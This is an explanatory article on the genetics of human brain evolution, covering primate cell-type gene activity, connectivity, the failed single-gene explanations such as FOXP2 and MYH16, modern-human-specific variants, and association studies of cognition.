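The number of genes found to differ in activity depends on how finely researchers sort the cells. *Accelerated cell-type-specific regulatory evolution*, by Dennis Joshy, Gabriel Santpere and Soojin Yi, compared humans, chimpanzees and macaques. Tasoff reports that the team found differences in about 5 to 10 per cent of 25,000 genes when it sorted cells into main types, and in 12 to 15 per cent when it sorted them into subtypes. Genes were more often more active in human cells than in chimpanzee cells. Among glia, oligodendrocytes had changed most.

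In *Comparative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of primate brains highlights human-specific regulatory evolution*, Suresh, Crow and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the temporal cortex data. They compared each gene's activity pattern across the 57 cell types and found extensive differences between humans and other primates in 24 per cent of genes. They then looked at which genes become more or less active together, since such genes often work together. Only 139 genes had a human-specific activity pattern and also varied in step with different genes in humans than in other animals.

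| Comparison | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jorstad and colleagues | Genes with human-specific activity in a given cell type | From under 100 to over 1,000 per type |
| Joshy, Santpere and Yi | Genes whose activity differs, by main cell type | About 1,250–2,500 |
| Joshy, Santpere and Yi | The same, by cell subtype | About 3,000–3,750 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Genes whose pattern across cell types differs extensively in humans | 3,383 of 14,131 |
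| Suresh and colleagues | Those that also changed partners | 139 |

Even the changes in the 139 genes may not be improvements. Mutations that disable these genes appear to do less harm than usual, which suggests that selection on them had weakened. Jorstad and colleagues conclude that relatively few cellular and molecular changes distinguish the adult human cortex, but they mean a few hundred genes, far more than the handful of causes in the few-changes view. Each of the other primates also had hundreds of genes with a pattern specific to that species.

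### Do the differing genes lie near HARs?

If selection on regulatory DNA caused many of these differences, the differing genes should tend to lie near HARs or near conserved DNA that humans have lost. Jorstad and colleagues found that 15 to 40 per cent of the genes with human-specific activity lie near such DNA, depending on the cell type. In many cell types this was more than expected by chance. Genes involved in synapses were especially common among these nearby genes. The genes with human-specific activity did not show the same tendency to lie near HAQERs.

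A gene can lie near a HAR without being controlled by it. The percentage of genes near HARs was highest in glia and blood-vessel cells, probably because the genes that changed in those cells have more non-coding DNA in and around them, which makes a nearby HAR more likely. Some genes with activity specific to other primates also lay near HARs more often than expected. The team linked 112 HARs to 92 of the human-specific genes using data on which stretches of DNA touch each other inside neurons.

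The most detailed example is PTPRG, a gene that helps organise synapses. One of its human accelerated regions (HARs) has lost a binding site for the transcription factor TWIST1, and the human version is a weaker enhancer than the chimpanzee one. In excitatory neurons, the HAR touches the start of PTPRG, and the gene is less active in humans than in chimpanzees in one type of excitatory neuron that makes a lot of TWIST1. But PTPRG is also less active in human microglia and two types of inhibitory neuron, where the HAR makes no such contact, so at least one other cause must be involved.

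### Long-distance connections

The arcuate fasciculus is a bundle of fibres that arches between the frontal lobe and the back of the brain. In humans it connects areas used to produce and understand speech. Researchers compare such bundles across species with diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water in the brain. Water moves more easily along fibres than across them, so software can estimate the fibres' routes. The estimates can miss small bundles or join two that only cross, and they do not show which way signals travel.

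In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues found that the human arcuate fasciculus has a large branch into the temporal lobe that is much smaller or absent in chimpanzees and macaques. Later work has shown that the difference is one of degree. In 2020, Fabien Balezeau and colleagues identified a corresponding pathway from the auditory cortex in monkeys and apes, so the tract is older than the human line. *Longitudinal connections and the organization of the temporal cortex* (2020) reports that great apes, especially chimpanzees, share with humans an expanded system of fibres between the occipital and temporal lobes. A further change in the human line extended upper tracts such as the arcuate into the temporal lobe.

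*Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025) compared connections across the whole cortex in humans, chimpanzees and macaques. The largest difference was in the middle temporal gyrus rather than the prefrontal cortex, and it came mainly from the longer arcuate fasciculus in humans. Jorstad and colleagues found nearly identical proportions of cell types in this region in humans and other great apes, so its long-distance wiring changed greatly without a new mix of cells.

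In 2019, Dirk Jan Ardesch and colleagues mapped the wiring of 57 human and 20 chimpanzee brains. Most of the connections they found only in humans joined areas of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes that combine information from several senses. These connections included language tracts. The human network was also more clearly divided into modules, groups of areas with dense connections to one another. Some of the apparently human-only connections may exist in chimpanzees but be too small for the method to detect.

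### How much of the rewiring follows from size

A brain cannot grow much larger without changing how its neurons connect. If every cortical neuron connected to a fixed fraction of all the others, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of connections. The neuroscientist Jon Kaas proposes that primates avoid this by keeping most connections local and using only a small minority of neurons for long-distance signals. According to SAPIENS, galagos (small primates) have about 100 cortical areas, marmosets 170, macaques 270 and humans 360. We would therefore expect a larger primate brain to have more areas and a more modular network.

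Brain size may also explain some differences between individual neurons. According to Lancaster, human neurons have longer and more branched input fibres than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area examined, and four times as many spines per neuron. Jorstad and colleagues note that the number of synapses per neuron rises predictably with brain size across primates. Lancaster's spine estimate may be too high. Humans have twice as many neurons as chimpanzees, so they would have eight times as many spines in a brain only about three times as large.

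In 2020, Nicole Eichert and colleagues tested whether the expansion and shifting of cortical areas could explain the human arcuate fasciculus. They used the pattern of myelin to match areas across macaques, chimpanzees and humans, then predicted where each fibre tract would end if the areas had only expanded and shifted. The predictions were accurate for several tracts but not for the arcuate fasciculus, which makes this tract the best evidence that the human brain is more than a scaled-up ape brain. Nobody has traced the human tract's extension to particular DNA changes, so it could have taken one or dozens.

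### One cause, many effects

Because one altered transcription factor can change the activity of many genes, a list of thousands of differing genes does not show how many DNA changes caused the differences. Caglayan and colleagues found a possible example in FOXP2, a transcription factor gene linked to an inherited speech disorder. It was more active in humans in two of 14 subtypes of excitatory neuron. In those subtypes, the team found 47 and 14 other genes with human-specific activity that lay near altered regulatory DNA with a FOXP2 binding site. These are predicted targets, and FOXP2 may not control all of them. If each upstream change affected 50 genes, fewer than 70 such changes could account for all 3,383 genes on Suresh and colleagues' list.

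Many of the human-specific genes are involved in synapses. Neurons in larger brains have more synapses, so any DNA change that enlarged the brain might indirectly alter the activity of hundreds of synapse genes. Jorstad and colleagues suggest comparing large-brained mammals that are not primates, to separate the effects of brain size from those of abilities such as language.

Differences can also have non-genetic causes. The humans and apes in these studies differed in diet, illness, experience and how they died. Caglayan and colleagues found that DNA that is unusually accessible in human excitatory neurons often has binding sites for FOS and JUN, transcription factors that neurons make when they are active. Part of the difference may therefore depend on how active the neurons had been. Jorstad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need to study more individuals to separate genetic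 from environmental effects.

In experiments with fused human-chimpanzee cells, changes in nearby DNA appeared to explain the differences for most genes in at least one cell type, which limits how much a few upstream changes could explain. Those cells were grown in a dish, so the proportion could be different in an adult cortex.

Lists of differences found in adult brains can also leave out important causes. A gene that made progenitors divide for a few extra days in the fetus may be inactive in adults, where its only remaining effect is a larger number of neurons. Samples from younger brains would help, but they are very scarce. *Charting the human-specific properties of gene expression networks*, a study of the infant prefrontal cortex, included samples from only two infant chimpanzees.

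## Single genes once proposed as the explanation

In the early 2000s, researchers mostly studied one gene at a time, and several teams proposed a single gene to explain a human trait. The best-known proposals were FOXP2 for speech, ASPM and MCPH1 for brain size, and MYH16 for a skull with room for a larger brain. All four fitted the view that few changes separate human from chimpanzee cognition, but later tests weakened the case for each.

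Three of these genes first drew attention because damage to them causes a disorder. *Evolution of language* explains that this is a useful starting point because researchers can compare the gene across species, work out when it changed, and test the changes in cells or animals. But a disorder only shows what happens when the gene fails, which may have little to do with how it changed during human evolution.

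### FOXP2 and speech

About half the members of a British family known as KE have severe difficulty articulating words and trouble with grammar, as Yong (2009) recounts in *Revisiting FOXP2 and the origins of language*. In 2001, Cecilia Lai and colleagues traced the disorder to a one-letter mutation in the gene FOXP2. An unrelated patient with similar symptoms had a chromosome break in the same gene.

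The next year, a team led by Wolfgang Enard compared the FOXP2 protein across species. Apart from two repetitive stretches, the human protein differs from the mouse one at only three of about 715 amino acids. Two of these changes (T303N and N325S) happened on the human line. The other happened during the 130 million years of evolution separating mice from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. At that rate, the human line should have gained about 0.05 changes in six million years, and the chance of two or more is about one in a thousand. A rate based on one change is very uncertain, but the team's own test, which also counted silent changes, gave a similar probability. Either selection had favoured the human changes or it had stopped removing changes to the protein.

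The team therefore looked for a selective sweep. When a helpful variant spreads quickly, it carries the neighbouring DNA with it, so most people end up with nearly the same stretch. New mutations then appear there, each in only a few people. Tajima's D measures the resulting surplus of rare variants by comparing two estimates of diversity. The first, π, is the average number of differences between two copies of the sequence. The second is S/a, where S is the number of positions that vary in the sample and a = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) for n copies. In a population of constant size without selection, the two are equal on average. Rare variants raise S but hardly affect π, so a surplus of them makes D negative.

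Enard's team sequenced about 14,000 DNA letters near the two changes in FOXP2, using 40 copies from 20 people. With 47 variable positions, two copies would differ at about 11 places on average if the gene had evolved without selection in a population of constant size, but they differed at only about four. Tajima's D, which measures this shortfall, was −2.20, and only one of 313 other human genes had a lower value. The team attributed the pattern to a selective sweep, in which a beneficial variant spreads quickly through a population. They dated the sweep to the last 200,000 years and suggested that better speech might have driven the expansion of modern humans.

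Ancient DNA contradicted that date. Krause, Lalueza-Fox and colleagues (2007), in *The derived FOXP2 variant of modern humans was shared with Neandertals*, found both changes in Neanderthals and concluded that the sweep happened before the two groups split. Coop, Bullaughey and colleagues (2008), in *The Timing of Selection at the Human FOXP2 Gene*, disputed this because living people carry old variants that survived the supposed sweep at low frequency. Such variants soon disappear by chance, so they are unlikely to have lasted more than 300,000 years after it. The sweep could still be recent if interbreeding had carried the changes between the groups, or if selection had favoured a different change nearby. *Linkage Disequilibrium Extends Across Putative Selected Sites in FOXP2* (2009) noted that no direct evidence linked either amino-acid change to the sweep.

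Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, then tested whether FOXP2 had undergone a recent selective sweep at all. They used 53 genomes from around the world and a larger set from the 1000 Genomes Project. They also calculated Tajima's D for regions across the genome to see what values population history alone would produce.

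| Sample | Genome average | Whole FOXP2 gene | Region Enard's team used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 genomes, pooled | −0.76 | −1.31* | −1.86 |
| Africans only | −0.43 | −0.57 | −1.23 |
| Non-Africans only | −0.16 | −0.66 | −1.28 |
| 1000 Genomes, pooled | −1.22 | −1.82* | −2.15 |
| Africans only | −0.50 | −1.11 | −1.18 |
| Non-Africans only | −1.19 | −1.45 | −2.22* |

The whole gene looks unusual only when Africans and non-Africans are pooled. Non-Africans descend from a small group that left Africa, so their DNA is similar, and the population growth that followed added many rare variants. Including a few Africans adds many more variable positions (S) but barely changes the average difference between two copies (π). This lowers Tajima's D, which compares these two measures, across the genome even without selection. In Enard's sample, 13 of the 20 people were non-African.

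One value in the table still fits a sweep, for non-Africans from the 1000 Genomes Project in the original region, but the 53 genomes did not reproduce it. D also varied greatly between neighbouring stretches of the gene, so a low value in one stretch is weak evidence of a sweep. Atkinson and colleagues could not rule out an ancient sweep, though. Their test for one was not significant (p = 0.68), but it counts protein changes, and FOXP2 has so few that the test could easily miss real selection.

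A third candidate was a variant in an intron of FOXP2 that most living people carry and Neanderthals lacked. Atkinson and colleagues found the ancestral version in 43 per cent of the gene copies they sampled from the ǂKhomani San of South Africa, who have ordinary language ability. The newer version is therefore not necessary for speech.

The two protein changes seem to affect the brain. According to *The FOXP2-Driven Network in Developmental Disorders and Neurodegeneration*, mice with both changes have less dopamine. Neurons in their striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps turn practice into habit, have longer input fibres and change their connections more readily. *Functional dissection of two amino acid substitutions unique to the human FOXP2 protein* tested the changes separately. T303N alone increased long-term depression, a lasting weakening of synapses, about as much as both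 changes together, while N325S had no such effect. N325S also occurs in carnivores and birds, but T303N has not been found in any other species. Mice with both changes make calls that differ only subtly from those of ordinary mice, and they move more quickly from deliberate to habitual performance on some learning tasks.

Comparisons with other animals do not suggest that FOXP2 alone controls vocal ability. *FOXP2*, a review of the gene, notes that whales learn their calls but have neither human change. *Accelerated FoxP2 Evolution in Echolocating Bats* reports that the gene evolved unusually fast in bats but leaves the reasons open. The KE family's disorder shows that human speech needs the gene, but not that changes to the gene produced speech, because chimpanzees have two working copies and cannot speak.

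FOXP2 is now one of several genes that researchers connect with speech. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* examined ten genes linked to language impairment and dyslexia, and suggests that several human changes, each with a fairly subtle effect, may together account for spoken and written language. The T303N change in FOXP2 could be one of them.

### ASPM, MCPH1 and brain size

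In primary microcephaly, a person's head circumference is at least three standard deviations below the average for their age and sex. Most cases result from inheriting two faulty copies of a gene, most often ASPM. Affected people have brains about the size of a chimpanzee's or gorilla's, according to *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)*. *Genetic Primary Microcephalies* reports that people with ASPM mutations have about half the usual volume of neocortex (most of the cerebral cortex), though their adult height is usually normal. Faults in MCPH1, also called microcephalin, cause the condition too. Both genes appear to help neural progenitors divide, and both changed quickly on the primate line leading to humans.

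In 2005, Bruce Lahn's group reported that selection was still acting on MCPH1 and ASPM. One variant of MCPH1 seemed to have arisen about 37,000 years ago (range 14,000 to 60,000), and one of ASPM about 5,800 years ago (range 500 to 14,000). Both were already common, which would be surprising if they had spread by chance. The dates fell close to the spread of symbolic behaviour in Europe and the growth of cities in the Near East, which invited speculation that the variants made people more intelligent.

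*Tone and genes* points out that these variants do not cause microcephaly. They are part of normal human variation, so the disorder is not evidence of their effects. In 2006, Roger Woods and colleagues found that the variants did not account for differences in brain size among healthy people. In 2007, a team including members of Lahn's group found that higher intelligence did not explain the variants' spread. A 2010 study did link variants in and around MCPH1 to cortex size, but only in women. *Genes, Cognition, and Communication* calls the episode "something of a cautionary tale" about reasoning from a disorder to ordinary variation.

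Researchers also disputed the evidence for selection. When a population spreads into new territory, variants carried by the few people at the front can become common across a region by chance. *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)* cites models in which population growth and geographic structure produce the pattern seen at both genes without selection. Even if selection favoured the variants, it may have done so because of an effect outside the brain, since cells elsewhere in the body also use MCPH1.

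Neither variant could explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because both are recent and the many people who lack them have ordinary human abilities.

Older changes to the same genes could still matter. *Large Phenotypic Variation of Individuals from a Family with a Novel ASPM Mutation* notes that losing ASPM has little effect on a mouse's brain, but experiments in ferrets support a major role for the gene in building a larger, folded cortex. The gene seems to affect how firmly apical radial glia stay attached to the ventricle. However, *Accelerated Evolution of the ASPM Gene Controlling Brain Size Begins Prior to Human Brain Expansion* dates the start of the gene's rapid evolution to before human brains expanded, so some of the changes may have helped to enlarge ape brains in general.

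In 2019, Chinese researchers reported that rhesus monkeys given the human MCPH1 gene did better than ordinary monkeys on short-term memory tests. The improvement could have come from the human DNA changes or from having an extra copy of the gene. Giving other monkeys an extra copy of the monkey version would separate these two effects.

### MYH16 and the jaw

MYH16 is a gene for a myosin, a protein that makes muscles contract, found in the powerful chewing muscles of most primates. A deletion has disabled the gene in humans. In 2004, Hansell Stedman and colleagues proposed that this loss shrank the jaw muscles, which attach to the skull, and so removed a barrier to braincase growth. They dated the deletion to about 2.4 million years ago, close to when brains began to enlarge in the human line.

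Dates like this rely on selection no longer removing harmful mutations from a gene once it is disabled. Changes that would have altered its protein then build up at the neutral rate, so the excess of such changes shows roughly how long the gene has been inactive. But a gene of this size gains only a few dozen changes in six million years, so a handful more or fewer can shift the date by millions of years.

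George Perry and colleagues later put the deletion at 5.3 million years ago. *Relative shortening and functional tethering of spinal cord in adolescent scoliosis* gives both dates and calls the hypothesis controversial. The older date leaves about three million years between the loss of the gene and the main growth of the brain. It would also mean that the australopiths, relatives of humans who lived during that gap, had already lost the gene but still had heavy jaws and brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's.

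Comparison with other mammals makes it less likely that losing the gene directly affected the brain. *The ancient sarcomeric myosins found in specialized muscles* reports that several lineages lost the gene independently, often small animals that need fast bites more than forceful ones. Kangaroos, ruminants and rabbits also lack this myosin, perhaps because they grind their food from side to side, according to *Pseudogenes document protracted parallel regression of oral anatomy in myrmecophagous mammals*. None of these animals developed an unusually large brain as a result.

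The human deletion is real, and it may have contributed to weaker chewing muscles. But a change in diet, such as softer food, could equally have come first and made the muscle protein unnecessary. Even on Stedman's account, the deletion only gave the brain room to grow, and other genetic changes would have had to produce the extra neurons.

### Why four failures do not settle the matter

Some researchers had doubted the single-gene approach from the start. *Evolution at Two Levels* argued that traits such as brain size and the speech areas of the cortex must have a "highly polygenic and largely regulatory basis". It objected to the exclusive focus on protein-coding DNA, naming FOXP2 and MYH16. Sikela (2006), in *The Jewels of Our Genome*, was more hopeful that researchers would find the key changes behind the human brain.

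The four cases are good evidence against the idea that one gene explains speech or brain size, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a handful of changes were important. The sweep that Enard's team reported would have happened in the last 200,000 years, about 3 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. A decisive change that became fixed three million years ago would probably leave no such trace in living people, so the absence of a recent sweep is little evidence against one. Researchers found three of the four genes through the well-known disorders they cause, but the few-changes view does not require the important genes to cause such disorders.

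The ASPM mutations support one part of the few-changes view, since they show that altering one gene can halve the volume of the human neocortex. But they are weak evidence that one mutation could produce an equally large increase, because breaking any one of many necessary parts can cause a loss, while an increase may require several parts to change together.

Later candidates such as ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL have better evidence because experimenters tested the human change itself, in animals and in human tissue. Researchers could test FOXP2 in a similar way by putting the ancestral amino acids into human neurons and the human ones into chimpanzee neurons. This could show whether T303N affects human cells as it does mouse cells, but not how much it contributed to speech.

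## What changed after the split from Neanderthals and Denisovans

Ancient DNA can help date the genetic changes that separate humans from chimpanzees. The two human changes in the FOXP2 protein, for example, seemed recent until researchers found them in Neanderthals. Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct group that scientists know mostly from DNA in a few bones and teeth, are the closest relatives of living people. Their ancestors split from ours about 600,000 years ago, roughly nine-tenths of the way from the chimpanzee split to the present. If these archaic humans carry a derived letter, the change is probably older than our split from them. If they have the ancestral letter and all living people have the derived one, the change probably spread later.

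### How ancient genomes date a change

Interbreeding can make this method unreliable because it can carry a newer change from one group to another. *Hypothesis*, a 2026 paper on the origin of Neanderthals, dates the split to 694,000 to 825,000 years ago, earlier than the usual estimates. It also reports that Neanderthals later gained about 5 per cent of their ancestry from the modern human line, perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. A change that living people share only with Neanderthals could therefore be younger than the split, while one that Denisovans also have is more likely to predate it.

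According to *Neanderthal and Denisovan Glutamate Dehydrogenase 2 Evolution and Clinical Significance*, two amino acids changed on the human line in GDH2, an enzyme that breaks down the signalling chemical glutamate. Neanderthals and Denisovans both have one of the changes. The other occurs in living people and later Neanderthals, but not in Denisovans or an older Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains. It may have reached the later Neanderthals through interbreeding.

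The common ancestors of all these groups also differed genetically from one another. Schaefer, Shapiro and Green (2021), in *An ancestral recombination graph of human, Neanderthal, and Denisovan genomes*, explain that much of this variation survived in both lines. A living person therefore often shares a DNA letter with a Neanderthal that other living people lack, without any interbreeding. To distinguish this inheritance from interbreeding, Schaefer and colleagues looked at the length and age of the shared stretches of DNA. Stretches break up over the generations, so long ones with a recent common ancestor suggest interbreeding, while short, old ones suggest inheritance from the common ancestors.

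### A shrinking list

The best-known list of modern human changes dates from 2014. *The evolutionary history of human spindle genes includes back-and-forth gene flow* reports that the list contains 31,389 single-letter differences, 96 of which alter amino acids in 87 proteins. Researchers therefore often say that about 100 protein changes separate modern from archaic humans.

The number fell when researchers had more genomes from living people, because at many positions a few people turned out to carry the ancestral letter. *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins* (Kuhlwilm and Boeckx, 2019) reports only 12,027 positions where everyone sampled had the derived letter and the archaic genomes had the ancestral one. Just 42 of these changes alter a protein. Including changes found in at least 90 per cent of gene copies raises the total to 136,435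 positions, with 647 protein changes in 571 genes.

Even the strict list included changes that are not fixed. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, searched the protein-coding DNA of about 455,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study, for the ancestral version of 37 supposedly fixed changes. They found 103 carriers at 17 positions, leaving 20 changes that may be fixed. About as many carriers had East Asian or African ancestry as European, although the sample had about 424,000 Europeans and only 7,000 people in the other two groups. A more diverse sample would probably shorten the list further.

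The number of changes that look fixed also depends on the population. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (2025) reports 490 protein changes that are specific to modern humans and fixed among ancient southern Africans, compared with 700 to 800 in each non-African group. Non-Africans are less genetically diverse, so more changes look fixed among them. Across all the groups, 79 genes remained, and the functions that stood out most involved the kidneys.

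New archaic genomes could remove more entries from the list if a Neanderthal carries the derived letter. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* added another detailed genome in 2026. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx expected new genomes to change their list only slightly, because Neanderthals varied little genetically.

Most of the changes lie outside genes. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx counted 1,952 fixed changes in known regulatory elements, and 20,971 at a frequency of 90 per cent or more. *Cis-regulatory landscapes in the evolution and development of the mammalian skull* describes reporter tests of such changes in stem cells, neural progenitors and bone-forming cells. Of the active sequences, 23 per cent differed in activity between the modern and archaic versions. At that rate, about 450 of the 1,952 fixed changes would affect gene activity if all of them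 were in active sequences, so the true number is probably lower.

Schaefer and colleagues compared 279 modern genomes with two Neanderthal genomes and one Denisovan genome, and estimated that 1.5 to 7 per cent of the genome is uniquely modern human. In Live Science's *As little as 1.5% of our genome is 'uniquely human'*, Green explained that in 7 per cent of the genome, living people are all more closely related to one another than to archaic humans. The 1.5 per cent is the part that also contains variants found in all living people and in no archaic human. The share of DNA letters that differ is far smaller than either figure. The population geneticist Alan Templeton, quoted by Associated Press (2021), questioned the team's assumption that changes fall randomly across the genome rather than clustering in hotspots.

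A change can be present in all living people and absent from archaic ones only where living people form a group of their own. This is true of 7 per cent of the genome, which helps to explain why the lists are short. At the mutation rate used earlier, one copy of the genome gains about 900,000 single-letter changes in 600,000 years, of which about 63,000 would fall in that 7 per cent. Some of those arose too late to reach everyone, so neutral change alone would produce a list of roughly the observed length.

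### What archaic humans already had

Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx note that ARHGAP11B, the extra copies of SRGAP2 and some human deletions of regulatory DNA all arose before the split. Denisovans also had the FOXP2 protein changes, according to *From fossils to mind*. The NOTCH2NL genes probably predate the split too. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* concludes that archaic humans probably shared the known human features of cortical progenitors, because they had the DNA responsible for those features.

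Most of the increase in brain size since the split from chimpanzees therefore did not require any of the changes on the modern human list, although some of the latest growth may have happened separately in each lineage. Modern human brains do differ in shape, becoming rounder early in life, and Kuhlwilm and Boeckx suggest this growth pattern may have contributed to cognitive differences.

### NOVA1

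NOVA1 is a protein that controls how neurons splice RNA. At one position, nearly all living people have the amino acid valine, while Neanderthals, Denisovans and other primates have isoleucine. A team led by Cleber Trujillo chose NOVA1 from 61 protein-coding differences, according to *Advances in development and application of human organoids*. In 2021 the team reported putting the ancestral version into human stem cells. Organoids grown from these cells were smaller and rougher, grew more slowly and had more dying cells, and 277 genes differed in activity (*Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models*).

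Tomislav Maricic and colleagues objected that the editing might have deleted one copy of the gene in some cells. This is easy to miss, because sequencing the target shows only the remaining copy, which looks correctly edited. Trujillo's team published a reply, but a later experiment supports the objection. *Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust* (2023) repeated the edit with the published method and with more precise ones. With the more precise methods, the share of cell clones with the wrong number of NOVA1 copies fell from 69 to 3 per cent, and the ancestral version no longer affected the size or shape of the organoids. The other reported effects may still be real, but the change in size and shape probably came from the editing.

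In 2025, Yoko Tajima and colleagues put the modern human version of the gene NOVA1 into mice, which altered RNA splicing and the animals' calls. Molz and colleagues describe the changes in the calls as slight. They consider any link to spoken language speculative until someone studies the speech of living people who carry the ancestral version.

### TKTL1

The modern version of the protein TKTL1 has arginine where the ancestral version has lysine. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version led to more outer radial glia and more neurons than the ancestral one, in experiments that included edited organoids and living animals. Disrupting the gene in fetal human tissue also reduced outer radial glia. Pinson and colleagues suggested that the change helped to enlarge the frontal lobe in modern humans. Other researchers then pointed out in a published comment that some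 living people carry the ancestral version.

To look for effects of the ancestral version in living people, Molz and colleagues identified 62 carriers in the UK Biobank, five of whom were unrelated and had brain scans. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the four men among the five had only the ancestral version. Their frontal lobe measurements mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 non-carriers. Among nine male carriers with education records, four had a degree.

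These results make a large effect unlikely but do not rule out a modest one. With five carriers, a comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. If frontal lobe area has a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, that is about 12 per cent, so an effect the size of HARE5's in mice would go unnoticed. UK Biobank participants are also volunteers, so people seriously affected by a variant could be missing from the sample.

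### KIF18A, KNL1 and SPAG5

These three proteins help separate chromosomes when a cell divides, and together they have six amino-acid changes specific to modern humans. Mora-Bermúdez, Kanis and colleagues (2022), in *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors in modern human than Neanderthal*, tested whether these changes explain why metaphase lasts longer in human apical progenitors than in chimpanzee ones. They edited mice to carry the modern amino acids and human stem cells to carry the ancestral ones. They also counted dividing cells in which a chromosome lagged behind the rest, which can leave a daughter cell with the wrong number of chromosomes.

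| Tissue | Version of KIF18A and KNL1 | Metaphase (minutes) | Cells with a lagging chromosome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | Ancestral | 4.6 | 7 of 323 |
| Mouse cortex | Modern human | 5.8 | 4 of 358 |
| Human organoids | Ancestral | 7.0 | 9 of 389 |
| Human organoids | Modern human | 9.2 | 4 of 410 |

Changing SPAG5 had no effect in mice. Changing KIF18A or KNL1 alone lengthened metaphase slightly, but not significantly, so the full effect seems to need changes in both. The edited cells were also checked for the missing gene copies that had complicated the NOVA1 work.

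The effect on metaphase is convincing because it appeared in both directions. The effect on lagging chromosomes is less certain, since neither comparison in the table would be statistically significant by itself. Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues suggest that the three changes in KIF18A and KNL1 may account for most of the difference in metaphase length between humans and apes. But that difference was about five minutes in their earlier organoids, and the edit removed only 2.2 minutes.

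Adult mice with the modern versions of the two proteins had a cortex of normal thickness and the normal number of neurons. Neanderthals had the ancestral versions and large brains, so a longer metaphase was probably not what gave humans their extra neurons. Any benefit would have come from fewer faulty cells, and nobody has tested whether that improves thinking.

### ADSL

The enzyme ADSL helps make purines, which cells use in DNA, energy supply and signalling. *Reduced purine biosynthesis in humans after their divergence from Neandertals* reports that one amino acid in ADSL changed from alanine to valine in modern humans. The change is as close to fixed as any on the list, since only one person in a database of 1.6 million genomes has the ancestral version.

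Ju, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*, studied mice with the human amino acid in this enzyme. The change makes the enzyme less stable, so the substances it normally processes build up. One of them roughly doubled in the mouse brain. The team kept edited and ordinary mice together and cut their access to water from 12 hours a night to three. When water became available, the edited females made 1.8 times as many of the first five visits as ordinary females. When only one corner of the cage had water, they made 2.8 times as many of the first 20 visits. Edited males behaved like ordinary males. The edited females were no stronger, faster or more dominant in other tests, and all the mice had learned to use the water corners equally quickly.

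Modern humans gained a second change, in regulatory DNA, that lowers the activity of the ADSL gene. At least 97 per cent of people carry a copy of this change, and the surrounding DNA shows signs of positive selection. Both changes reduce the enzyme's activity, which suggests that the reduction was useful.

The benefit of the regulatory change is unclear. It raises the level of another of these substances in the fluid around the brain, and genetic variants that do the same tend to go with slightly lower intelligence scores (a genetic correlation of −0.13). This result gives no reason to think that selection favoured the change for making people more intelligent, though Ju and colleagues caution that modern intelligence tests may not measure what mattered at the time.

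### How different were Neanderthal minds?

Researchers disagree about how much Neanderthal and modern human cognition differed. Molz and colleagues note that archaeologists increasingly find signs of similar behaviour. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx add that repeated interbreeding implies the two were broadly similar, and expect any differences to be subtle compared with those between humans and chimpanzees. But they also cite evidence that archaic DNA is unusually rare in genes active in brain regions important for language, which suggests that selection removed it from modern humans.

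If Neanderthals thought much as we do, most of the cognitive advance over chimpanzees came before the split, among the millions of changes that are not on the list. If they were far less capable, some of the listed changes probably mattered a great deal, but the candidates would still include thousands of regulatory changes and about a hundred protein changes. Researchers have tested only about eight of those proteins in the laboratory. *Human-specific lncRNAs contributed critically to human evolution by distinctly regulating gene expression* (2026) examined RNA molecules found only in humans and suggests that their effects on gene activity evolved continuously from archaic to modern humans. This fits gradual change better than one late breakthrough, although the evidence relies partly on predicted binding sites.

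## How many variants affect cognitive ability, and what that says about species

The experiments on NOVA1, TKTL1 and the other modern human changes each tested a few DNA letters. Association studies test millions of letters at once, but only letters that differ among living people. They show that thousands of variants affect cognitive ability. Whether this supports the many-changes view depends on how closely the variation among people resembles the difference between species.

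### How an association study works

In a genome-wide association study, researchers measure a trait in many people and read each person's DNA at millions of positions where people differ. At each position, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular letter. For each position, the researchers fit a straight line relating the trait to the number of copies, adjusting for age, sex and ancestry, and the slope estimates the effect of one extra copy.

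With millions of tests, chance produces many apparent effects. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the tests amount to about a million independent ones. The usual threshold for significance is therefore 0.05 divided by a million, or 5 × 10⁻⁸. Shared inheritance also means that a significant variant only marks a region of the genome, and the effect may come from a neighbouring variant.

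Researchers compute a polygenic score to test how well the variants together predict a trait. For each variant, they multiply the number of copies a person carries by the variant's estimated effect, then add up the results across the genome. They test the score on people who were not in the original study and usually report the share of the trait's variance, or spread, that it explains.

### Test scores and years of schooling

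Savage (2018) reported 205 genomic regions associated with intelligence and a genetic score that explained up to 5.2 per cent of the variance in new samples. A later preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, reports a score that explains 16.4 per cent of the variance in fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) in the UK Biobank. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* analysed six related traits together and found 3,842 regions, though some may have little effect on test scores.

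Even the strongest common variants have small effects. One changes an amino acid in SLC39A8, a protein that carries metals into cells. Each copy of the less common version is associated with a score about 0.05 standard deviations (less than one IQ point) lower on a general measure of cognition, according to *SLC39A8.p.(Ala391Thr) is associated with poorer cognitive ability*. About 7.5 per cent of gene copies have this version, so it explains about 0.035 per cent of the variance in scores.

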